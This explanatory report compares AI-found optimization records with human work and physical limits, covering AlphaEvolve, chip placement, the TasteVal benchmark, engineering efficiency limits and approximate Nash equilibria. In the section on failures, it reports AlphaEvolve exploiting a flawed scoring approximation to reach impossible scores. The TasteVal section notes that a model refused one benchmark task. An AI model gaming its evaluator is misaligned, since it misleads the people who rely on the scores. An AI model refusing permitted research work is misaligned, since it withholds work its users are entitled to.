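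Speeding up one part of a system often speeds up the whole system much less. The 23% speed-up in matrix multiplication code shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies this code had taken about 5% of the training time.

Small gains can also compound. A computer can multiply large matrices by dividing them into 4 × 4 grids of blocks, then multiplying the blocks in the same way, repeatedly. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided six times, so saving one multiplication in 49 at each level saves almost 12% of the multiplications overall. The saving in time would be smaller, because additions and moving data also take time.

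### Where AI gains more

The percentages are hard to interpret without a bound on the best possible result. In the minimum overlap problem, mathematicians had already proved that the value can't be lower than 0.379005, so nobody could have improved the old record by more than about 0.5%. For balls in 11 dimensions, the best proven upper limit is 868. The true maximum could therefore be up to 47% above the old record, and AlphaEvolve's extra ball may close very little of that gap.

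AlphaEvolve's larger gains came mostly where people had searched less. The attention code in the table was compiler output, in a format meant for debugging rather than for editing by hand, so few engineers would have tried to improve it line by line. Experts wrote the rule for matrix multiplication, but they had to find one rule that suits matrices of many shapes, and tuning it took months.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. One problem is to find how flat the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be when both come from the same distribution. On a scale where 1 is completely flat, the record before AlphaEvolve was 0.8892. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods,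 which repeatedly adjust all the numbers that define a solution in the direction that improves its score fastest.

When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient methods, added some refinements, and reached 0.961 with a distribution made of 50,000 steps. This is 8% above the original record and closes about 65% of the gap between that record and 1. The 0.8% gain in the first experiment was therefore only a small part of the improvement that was possible.

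Beating a published record may also be cheap. On a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the best result in the literature with a small language model for a few dollars. This reflects how little computing had been spent on the record as much as it reflects the AI's ability. On a harder problem, the small model couldn't find the best constructions.

A problem can be studied for decades and still leave much room for improvement. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements came from grids and had only slightly more than *n* such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some fixed δ above zero, and for arbitrarily large *n*, there are arrangements with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The ratio of this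 number to the old record grows without limit as *n* increases. People could have seen from an upper bound that so much room might remain, but most experts believed the conjecture.

### Records that didn't last

People have sometimes beaten AI records quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the unit-distance result within weeks, and researchers in Berlin used a commercial solver to beat several of AlphaEvolve's records. Both cases suggest the AI had found a better starting point rather than the optimum.

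The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that some of the records mattered. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he points out that the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for ordinary matrices the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144. The objection lost much of its force in June 2025, when Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

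The previous record of 592 balls came from studying symmetric arrangements in general, which also gave records in other dimensions. Davis suspects that work will be more useful to mathematicians than the one extra ball in the 593 arrangement, though he stresses that he is not an expert.

The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and it also worked with language models that anyone can download. General models have since done some of this work without an evolutionary system around them. In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra produced new results on ten long-open problems, including tighter upper bounds on how densely balls can fill space in high dimensions. These bounds lower the proven limit on density but don't improve the best known packing, and AlphaEvolve wasn't designed to prove such limits.

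### Failures and human help

A list of records looks more impressive when it leaves out the failures. Novikov and colleagues gave success rates but described only the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. Davis counted 13 such problems and asked for details of the other 37 or more. He also asked how much human time and computing each result took.

Georgiev and colleagues answered part of this criticism by publishing the outcomes for all 67 problems they tried, including failures. One task was to overlap *n* thin triangles that point in different directions so that they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of *n*, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within an hour or two. But when the researchers asked for one simple method that works for every *n*, AlphaEvolve's programs did worse than Keich's construction on large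 cases. AlphaEvolve became competitive only after the researchers suggested his construction as a starting point.

Such hints often made a large difference. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the researchers told it that better ones existed, before showing it any. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a problem always got much better results from the system than other users. The team usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many of these records are therefore fairly described as wins by experts using AlphaEvolve over earlier experts who worked without it.

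Flaws in the evaluator can also inflate scores. In one early experiment, the scoring code approximated a continuous curve by sampling it at separate points. AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by finding extremely jagged functions for which this approximation was wrong. A mathematician can spot an impossible score, but a false gain of 2% in a company's simulator might look plausible. Google therefore also tested the data-center rule on recent workloads it hadn't used in the search, and measured the gain again after introducing the rule.

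OpenAI's August announcement put the computing cost at no more than about $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that it didn't say how many problems the company had tried without success. AlphaEvolve's announcement had the same omission. OpenAI's October 2026 release did include such a figure, which implies that the company got results on about 9% of the problems it tried.

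### The chip-placement dispute

The longest dispute over whether AI beats the best human solution is about chip design. A chip contains large blocks, such as memory, which designers must place so that the wires stay short and the chip runs fast without using too much power. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained by trial and error could place these blocks in under six hours. They said its layouts were at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months.

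Critics asked whether the comparison included the best alternatives. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method from Google's partial code and tested it in 2023. Commercial design software usually gave better layouts, and so did *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* that the *Nature* paper had left out the data needed to check its claims.

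Google's researchers replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not tested their method as published. The group hadn't first trained the network on other chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too early. They also said the group's test chips were older and simpler than Google's. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum that gave more detail about the method, now called AlphaChip.

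Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips. It reports that on Trillium, the average wire length was 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Google's use of the method is good evidence that it works well for the company, but doesn't show that it beats the best available software, because outsiders can't run their own tools on Google's confidential designs. If a commercial program could also have saved 6%, the engineers' layouts are the wrong baseline.

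### Choosing experiments

A planner can also do better by learning more from each attempt. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this for AI research using eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, in which the best achievable score is far beyond what experts reach. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, which separates research judgment from programming skill.

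Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, and the same agent wrote their code. They were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the baseline.

They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The average covers seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused to do the other one. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with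 $9,123 for an expert.

A model that is 2.3 times as efficient as an expert may produce results that are only slightly better. Suppose an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model has 100 after 20. The model is twice as efficient but only 5 points ahead at the 20-hour mark. When returns diminish, a small lead in quality corresponds to a large saving in computing. This probably explains why the two measures have grown at different rates. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

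The models made progress mainly by combining known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature, and none contained an entirely new component. The experts' solutions didn't either. About 72% of them combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard one, and 8% changed a known component. Invention evidently didn't separate good results from bad ones within 40 hours of computing, so the test can't be used to tell whether models or experts would do better on a problem that requires it.

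The experts did have some better habits. The strongest first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

Real research also lacks a reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, which then had to build their own tests. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 understates how well the model would do in a fair comparison. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

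Skill at choosing which problem to work on is harder to measure because nobody can run every proposed project and compare the outcomes. Anthropic's benchmark, TASTE, relies instead on the opinions of experienced researchers. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the better one in each pair. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that disagrees with the experts may therefore sometimes be right, and the only way to find out would be to carry out both projects.

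## Which engineering designs are already near a physical limit?

Engineers can often judge how close a design is to the best possible one more precisely than anyone can judge AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 balls, which has no known tight limit. The laws of physics limit how much energy a machine can convert and how much data a radio link can carry. The best large electric motors are within 1% of their physical limit, so even a perfect designer could hardly make them more efficient. Computers, however, use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the physical minimum.

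### Motors and transformers

An electric motor can't deliver more energy than it draws, so its efficiency can't exceed 100%. In 2025 the engineering company ABB measured 99.13% on a 56-megawatt motor for an Indian steel plant, beating its own 2017 record of 99.05%. A perfect motor would deliver only about 0.9% more energy from the same input. Large power transformers, which have no moving parts, typically lose less than 0.5% of the energy passing through them.

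### Error-correcting codes

Noise on a radio link flips some of the transmitted bits. An *error-correcting code* adds extra bits that let the receiver correct these errors. The simplest code sends every bit three times and has the receiver take the majority, but this makes the message three times as long.

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired while transmitting at any rate below a fixed *capacity*, and that no code is reliable above it. If the link has a bandwidth of *W* hertz and the signal is SNR times as strong as the noise, the capacity in bits per second is

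*W* log₂(1 + SNR).

For example, a link with a bandwidth of 1 MHz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 million bits per second.

Shannon's formula comes from counting how many messages the receiver can tell apart. A message sent as *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. If the signal has power *S* and the noise has power *N*, the noise moves this point somewhere within a ball of radius about √(*nN*). All the received points lie in a larger ball of radius about √(*n*(*S* + *N*)). The receiver can distinguish two messages only if their small balls barely overlap, and the large ball has room for about (1 + *S*/*N*)^(*n*/2) small ones, which is ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per number. A link of bandwidth *W* can carry 2*W* independent numbers per second, so its capacity is *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second.

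Shannon also showed that a long code chosen at random almost reaches capacity. But decoding it by comparing the received signal with every possible message takes exponential time. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the half-century search for codes that are easy to decode and nearly as good.

Engineers measure the remaining gap in *decibels* (dB), calculated as 10 log₁₀ of the signal power a code needs divided by the minimum power under Shannon's formula. A gap of 3 dB means using twice the minimum power, and 1 dB means using 26% more than the minimum. A standard way of sending two bits per second per hertz without any code has a gap of 7.8 dB, because it needs about six times the minimum power to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000.

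*Low-density parity-check codes* nearly eliminate this gap. Each extra bit makes the sum of a small group of bits even, and the decoder repeatedly uses these checks to update its estimate of every bit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated such a code with blocks of ten million bits and got within 0.040 dB of the limit. A perfect code would use only 0.9% less power.

Few applications can wait for ten million bits before decoding. Arıkan (2008) proved in *Channel polarization* that another family, *polar codes*, reaches capacity with fast decoding. But *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) points out that this result holds only as blocks grow ever longer, not at any fixed length. Short messages have a stricter limit because the noise varies more from one short block to the next.

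A code can also be close to the limit by one measure and poor by another. In tests described in *Quantum LDPC codes with design rate 1/5 and good performance* (2026), a code from the 5G mobile standard started to work at a signal level close to Shannon's limit, but at higher levels its error rate fell more slowly. Most of its failures there went undetected because the decoder chose a valid message that wasn't the one sent.

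### Wind rotors

A wind turbine can't take all the energy out of the wind, because air that lost all its energy would stop behind the rotor and keep more air from passing through. In 1920, the German physicist Albert Betz published a calculation of how much a rotor should slow the air to extract the most energy. He treated the rotor as a thin disc of area *A* that slows air of density ρ evenly.

1. The wind approaches at speed *v* and leaves at speed *xv*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. If its speed at the rotor is *u*, a mass of ρ*Au* passes through every second.
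2. The force on the rotor equals the momentum the air loses per second, ρ*Au* · *v*(1 − *x*). Multiplying by *u* gives the power, ρ*Au*² · *v*(1 − *x*).
3. The power also equals the kinetic energy the air loses per second, ½ρ*Au* · *v*²(1 − *x*²).
4. These two expressions are equal only if *u* = *v*(1 + *x*)/2, so the speed at the rotor is the average of the speeds before and after it.
5. Substituting this speed into step 3 gives a power of ½ρ*Av*³ · ½(1 + *x*)(1 − *x*²).

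Without the turbine, the wind crossing the same area would carry power ½ρ*Av*³, so the turbine captures a fraction ½(1 + *x*)(1 − *x*²) of that power. This fraction is zero if the air doesn't slow down (*x* = 1) and one half if it stops (*x* = 0).

The slope of this expression is ½(1 + *x*)(1 − 3*x*), which is zero at *x* = 1/3. The maximum is ½ · 4/3 · 8/9 = 16/27, or 59.3%. To reach it, a 12 m/s wind should pass the rotor at 8 m/s and leave at 4 m/s.

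At their best wind speeds, good modern turbines turn roughly half of the wind's energy into electricity, so reaching the physical limit would add about 19% to their output. They lose energy to friction on the blades, air slipping around the tips, swirl behind the rotor, and the generator. But a manufacturer can gain more by making the rotor bigger. Blades 10% longer sweep 21% more area, which adds more power than perfecting the original turbine would.

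### Silicon solar cells

A solar cell produces electricity when a *photon*, a particle of light, frees an electron in the cell. This takes a minimum energy, the material's *bandgap*, which is 1.12 electronvolts (eV) for silicon. A photon with 1 eV passes through the silicon. A blue photon with 2.8 eV frees an electron, but the other 1.68 eV turns into heat almost immediately. A material with a larger bandgap loses less of each absorbed photon's energy as heat but absorbs fewer photons.

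Some freed electrons also fall back before they can leave the cell, emitting light. Any material that absorbs light must also emit some, so no design can avoid this loss. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser combined these effects to calculate the highest possible efficiency for each bandgap. *How absorber chemistry shapes sustainability, stability and end-of-life options* gives this limit as about 33% for the best bandgap and 32.2% for silicon.

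Silicon's true limit is lower because silicon emits light poorly. Its freed electrons last long enough to lose energy through *Auger recombination*, in which an electron falls back and passes its energy to another electron, which turns it into heat. *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) and *Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019) both give an efficiency limit of 29.4% once this loss is included.

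In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a silicon solar cell with an efficiency of 28.29%, certified by a German institute (Casey, 2026, *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*). It was the company's third record of the year, after 28.04% and 28.13%. 每日经济新闻's *28.29%！隆基晶硅电池效率再破世界纪录* (2026) calculates that the new cell reaches 96.2% of the theoretical limit. An earlier edition of the standard efficiency tables listed the company's record as 27.81% (pv magazine, 2026).

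The new cell could still improve by 14% before reaching the 32.2% limit, but by only 3.9% before reaching the 29.4% limit. Most of the apparent room for improvement exists because the calculation of the higher limit left out a loss that no silicon cell can avoid.

### Gas turbines

A combined-cycle power plant burns gas to drive a turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Like any engine that runs on heat, it has to discard some of that heat. Suppose it takes in heat *Q* at temperature *T*ₕ and discards heat at a lower temperature *T*꜀, both measured from absolute zero. The incoming heat carries *entropy* of *Q*/*T*ₕ. By the second law of thermodynamics the engine must discard at least as much entropy, which takes waste heat of at least *Q* · *T*꜀/*T*ₕ. The highest possible efficiency is therefore

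1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures a heat engine works between limit the share of heat it can turn into work. Gas enters the best turbines at about 1,600 °C (1,873 kelvin), so with surroundings at 15 °C (288 kelvin), the limit is 85%. The record efficiency for a combined-cycle plant is 64.18%, which Guinness World Records lists for Keadby 2 in England, verified in May 2024.

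That comparison overstates the headroom, because the plant doesn't take in all its heat at 1,600 °C. If the compressed air enters the burner at 500 °C, it absorbs heat at every temperature from 500 to 1,600 °C. The effective average temperature is about 970 °C (1,243 kelvin), which lowers the limit to 77% and the headroom from 32% to 20%.

Much of that 20% is hard to reach. The gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades, so engineers blow cooler air through the blades, which reduces the plant's power output. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) quotes Hartmut Spliethoff, an energy researcher at the Technical University of Munich, as saying that engineers still consider about 65% the upper limit for thermal plants. When its turbine set an earlier record of about 62.2% in 2016, GE said that raising efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development,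 but the record rose by two percentage points in the next eight years.

### Computing

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so the computer gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat at temperature *T*. Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

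JEDI, a German machine that was the most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 list of June 2025, performed about 73 billion 64-bit calculations per joule. Each calculation took about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, nearly five billion times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. On an ordinary chip, each calculation erases many bits. If we assume it erases 10,000, JEDI still used about 500,000 times the minimum energy.

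A useful computer can't reach that minimum. Random thermal motion flips a bit held in place by energy *E* with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). At Landauer's energy the probability is one half, so the bit would be useless. Reducing the probability to one in 10²⁰ takes about 66 times as much energy, and charging the wires between transistors takes more. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. That improvement is far smaller than Landauer's limit allows, but far larger than the improvement left for a motor or a silicon cell.

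### Materials and proteins

For many materials, nobody knows a tight limit to compare current performance with. In 1993 researchers found a copper oxide that conducts electricity without resistance at up to about 134 kelvin at normal pressure. No known law rules out a material that does so at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. Designers can't search for such a material by exact calculation.

In principle, quantum mechanics predicts a material's properties from its atoms. But electrons repel one another, so a computer has to describe them jointly instead of one at a time. If 10 electrons share 20 places, with at most one in each, there are 184,756 possible arrangements, and an exact calculation needs a number for every one. With 50 electrons and 100 places, there are about 10²⁹ arrangements, too many for any computer to store. Even a small crystal sample contains far more than 50 electrons.

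*Density functional theory* avoids the list of arrangements. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The usual method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take eight times as long.

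Density functional theory would be exact if physicists knew the full formula relating electron density to energy, but they have to approximate one part of it. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient general method for computing the exact formula could be used to solve a class of problems at least as hard as those in NP, so such a method is unlikely to exist.

The approximations are good enough for much of materials science. They usually predict the spacing between atoms to within 1% or 2%, and researchers use them to screen thousands of compounds before making a few in the laboratory. They are less accurate for some other properties. For example, a common version gives silicon a bandgap of about 0.6 eV instead of 1.12 eV, which would badly mislead a solar-cell designer. More accurate methods exist, but with one standard choice, doubling the number of atoms multiplies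 the computation by 128. Chemists therefore often use a fast method to pick candidates and a slower, more accurate one, or an experiment, to check them.

Protein designers have a similar problem. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹³⁰, and finding the best one is NP-hard in standard models. Physics does set a rough limit for *enzymes*, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because an enzyme can't act on a molecule until the two meet. They meet by random motion in water, which limits the enzyme's efficiency to about 10⁹ per molar per second, and a few natural enzymes come close to that.

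In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute reported a computer-designed enzyme with an efficiency above 10⁵ for a standard test reaction. In principle, an enzyme could be up to 10,000 times as efficient. But nobody knows whether any protein can carry out that reaction so fast, so the achievable improvement could be much smaller.

| Design | Best result | Limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
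| Large power transformer | Over 99.5%, typical | 100% | Under 0.5% |
| Large electric motor | 99.13% (2025) | 100% | 0.9% |
| Error-correcting code, very long blocks | 0.040 dB above minimum power (2001) | 0 dB | 0.9% less power |
| Silicon solar cell | 28.29% (2026) | 29.4% | 3.9% |
| Wind rotor | About 50%, typical of good turbines | 59.3% | About 19% |
| Combined-cycle plant | 64.18% (2024) | About 77% | About 20% |
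| Supercomputer, energy per calculation | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules (2025) | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | About 500,000 times less energy |
| Designed enzyme | Over 10⁵ (2025) | About 10⁹ | Up to 10,000 times |

### Changing the design problem

The main objection to this kind of table is that each limit applies only to the problem as stated. The 29.4% limit is for a cell with silicon as its only absorber. A *tandem cell* adds a layer of perovskite, a crystal with a larger bandgap, on top of the silicon. If that bandgap is 1.7 eV, a 2.8 eV blue photon loses 1.1 eV in the top layer instead of 1.68 eV in the silicon. Red and infrared light passes through to the silicon below. In July 2026, LONGi (2026) announced a tandem cell with 35.5% efficiency, above the limit for any cell with a single absorber.

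Radio engineers did something similar by adding antennas. With one antenna at each end, the link whose signal is 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 bits per second per hertz. If both ends have a second antenna, and the signals travel by paths different enough for the receiver to separate them, the sender can divide the same total power between two streams. Each stream is then 7.5 times as strong as the noise and can carry about 3.1 bits, for a total of 6.2 bits, a gain of 54%. Closing a 1 dB gap on the original link would gain only about 8%.

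This doesn't violate Shannon's theorem, which still limits each stream. Senders can save power by using weak signals more often than strong ones. On a simple link with steady noise, this saves at most 1.53 dB, but *Probabilistic Shaping in MIMO* (2025) achieves a larger gain with several antennas.

Power plants can avoid Carnot's limit by not burning the fuel. A *fuel cell* turns chemical energy directly into electricity. In 2025 the German company Reverion reached 74.2% efficiency with a fuel-cell plant in a shipping container that runs on biogas, compared with 64.18% at Keadby 2. The company calls this a world record for thermal power plants, but a fuel cell isn't a heat engine, so the result doesn't show that a gas turbine could do better. Computers might also avoid Landauer's limit, which applies to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backward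 could in theory use less energy, but nobody has built a competitive one.

These cases show that a component's closeness to its physical limit is weak evidence that a clever designer has little left to gain. A designer who wants cheap electricity doesn't have to use a silicon cell or a turbine. This objection is strongest when many technologies could meet a broad goal. It is weaker when the design is fixed, as when a factory needs a motor that draws as little electricity as possible.

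### New limits, and cost

But each new design has its own limit. A tandem cell with two layers can't exceed about 43% efficiency, so the 35.5% cell's output could rise by at most 21%. With unlimited layers, the limit in ordinary sunlight is about 68%. A fuel cell can't produce more electricity than the useful chemical energy in its fuel, which puts the limit for methane close to 100% as efficiency is usually calculated. Adding antennas helps only while the signal paths remain different enough to separate.

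Cost and manufacturing often stop progress well before these limits do. pv Europe lists an efficiency of 34.3% for a 261 cm² LONGi tandem cell, but 31.4% and 29.4% for complete panels. The perovskites in tandem cells also tend to break down in heat and moisture, while buyers expect a panel to last for decades. Even commercial silicon cells reach only about 24%, according to *How absorber chemistry shapes sustainability, stability and end-of-life options*. Matching the laboratory record for silicon would raise their output by 18%, several times the gain from taking the record cell to its limit.

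The same is true of motors. ABB says that motors of the same type as the record holder are typically 98.2% to 98.5% efficient. It expects the steel plant to save about $5.9 million in electricity over 25 years compared with using ABB's standard design, and to recover the extra cost in just over three months. Those figures imply that the better design costs about $60,000 more. If ABB is right, many buyers have been passing up an improvement that engineers already knew how to make.

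*Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* (Bezner, Cil and colleagues, 2026) argues that closeness to the Shannon limit is no longer the main measure of a code's quality in mobile networks. It calls for decoders that use a tenth of the energy, respond in under a millisecond and fit on small chips. Moving and storing data inside the decoder now takes far more energy than the arithmetic. A designer could improve energy use, response time and chip size without getting any closer to the Shannon limit.

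No comparable theorem gives the lowest possible price of a product. Between 2010 and 2020, solar panel prices fell by roughly 90%, while the efficiency of a typical panel rose only from about 15% to 20%. Most of the savings came from cheaper silicon, thinner wafers, larger factories and faster production. The cost of glass, metal and labor sets a minimum price, but manufacturers can change the materials and the process, so nobody knows how far the price could still fall.

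## How much can an approximate equilibrium strategy lose?

A strategy's value in a contest depends on the actions of an opponent who can look for its weaknesses, whereas the limit on a solar cell's efficiency stays the same as engineers work toward it.

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner $1. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent, so if both players do this, neither can gain by switching. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

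Now suppose Ann plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average profit of 10 cents a round, and no other reply earns more. Ann's *exploitability*, the amount her strategy loses relative to equilibrium play against a perfect response, is therefore 10 cents. If both players use Ann's strategy, they break even on average, but either could gain 10 cents a round by always playing paper instead. Their strategies form an *ε-Nash equilibrium* with ε equal to 10 cents, because neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

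Ann breaks even against a player who chooses at random and wins money from one who always plays scissors. Her record against those two opponents would not show that she has a weakness.

### Two players with opposed interests

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a win with rock now pays $2, while other wins still pay $1. Ann wants probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* for rock, paper and scissors that maximize *v*, her average earnings against the worst reply. She only has to consider three replies, because mixing moves can't hurt her more than the most damaging single move:

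- against rock, *p* − 2*s* ≥ *v*;
- against paper, *s* − *r* ≥ *v*;
- against scissors, 2*r* − *p* ≥ *v*.

The probabilities must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The solution is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, with *v* = 0. Doubling the reward for rock makes paper the most common move, because each player has to guard against the other's rock.

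The constraints also prove that no strategy can guarantee more. Adding the rock constraint, twice the paper constraint and the scissors constraint cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≥ 4*v*. The weights 1, 2 and 1 are the proportions in which the opponent should play the three moves. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. This amount is the *value* of the game.

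An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least the value on average, even against a far more intelligent opponent who knows its probabilities. Only the individual random choices have to stay secret. But a safe strategy may not profit from an opponent's mistakes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random earns nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

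The linear program needs a table of all the players' strategies, which can be enormous. Suppose a token moves around a network. Ann chooses the next link at some positions, Bob chooses it at others, and it is random at the rest. Ann wants a high average reward per move, and Bob wants a low one. If Ann controls 100 positions with two links each, she has 2^100 strategies. For decades nobody had a fast method for solving such *stochastic games*.

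In 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm that takes time 2^O((log *L*)²), where *L* is the length of the game's description. This is *quasipolynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently reached quasipolynomial time with a more general method, which repeatedly shrinks a box containing the vector of all positions' values. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, then gave an algorithm that is polynomial if the number of chance positions is fixed. This includes games without chance, for which people had sought a polynomial algorithm since at least the 1980s. But the exponent in their bound doubles with each chance position, so ten chance positions multiply the exponent by about a thousand.

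### PPAD

In most conflicts both sides can gain or both can lose, so the linear program no longer works. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) recounts that John Nash proved in 1951 that every game has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a way to find one. It relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that if you stir a cup of coffee smoothly, at least one point ends up where it started. In a game, the points are combinations of strategies and the stirring shifts each player's probabilities toward actions that would earn more, so a combination that doesn't move is an equilibrium.

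NP-hardness is a poor fit for this problem, because the answer to "Does an equilibrium exist?" is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou defined a different class, *PPAD*, around a problem called End-of-Line, which is like walking through a building whose rooms have 100-bit numbers. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and two short programs compute which rooms they lead to. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can't return to a room you have already visited, because it would need an extra entrance, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But the walk could take 2^100 steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

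A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended this to two-player games. Finding an approximate equilibrium can be just as hard if the allowed error, ε, is small enough. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), the first result covers an ε that is exponentially small in the size of the game, and the second covers one that is only polynomially small, such as 1/*N* for *N* actions. Neither result rules out a fast method for a fixed error, such as 1% of the payoff range.

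### What fast algorithms guarantee

To compare errors across games, researchers scale payoffs so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. On this scale, a simple algorithm for two-player games by Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an ε of 0.5.

1. Choose any action for Ann.
2. Give Bob his best reply to it.
3. Find Ann's best reply to Bob's action, and have her toss a coin between this and her original action.

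Half the time, Ann plays a best reply to Bob, so she gains nothing by switching. The rest of the time she gains at most 1, so her average gain is at most 0.5. The same limit applies to Bob, because his action is a best reply whenever Ann plays her original one.

This is a weak guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors with a tie worth 0.5, two players who always play rock are in a 0.5-Nash equilibrium, because the best switch, to paper, would raise either player's payoff by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

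Better algorithms reduced the error to 0.3393, a record that stood for 15 years, and then to 1/3. A preprint by Davit Gondauri reported an improvement of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ over 1/3. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li) reduced the error to about 0.3095. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee. For games in which both players have the same actions and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives an error of about 0.293.

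### Any fixed accuracy by sampling

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed how to find an ε-approximate equilibrium in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ε > 0. Their argument starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem even if nobody has found it.

1. Each player draws *k* actions at random from their own equilibrium strategy, with repeats allowed. From then on, they play a random action from this sample.
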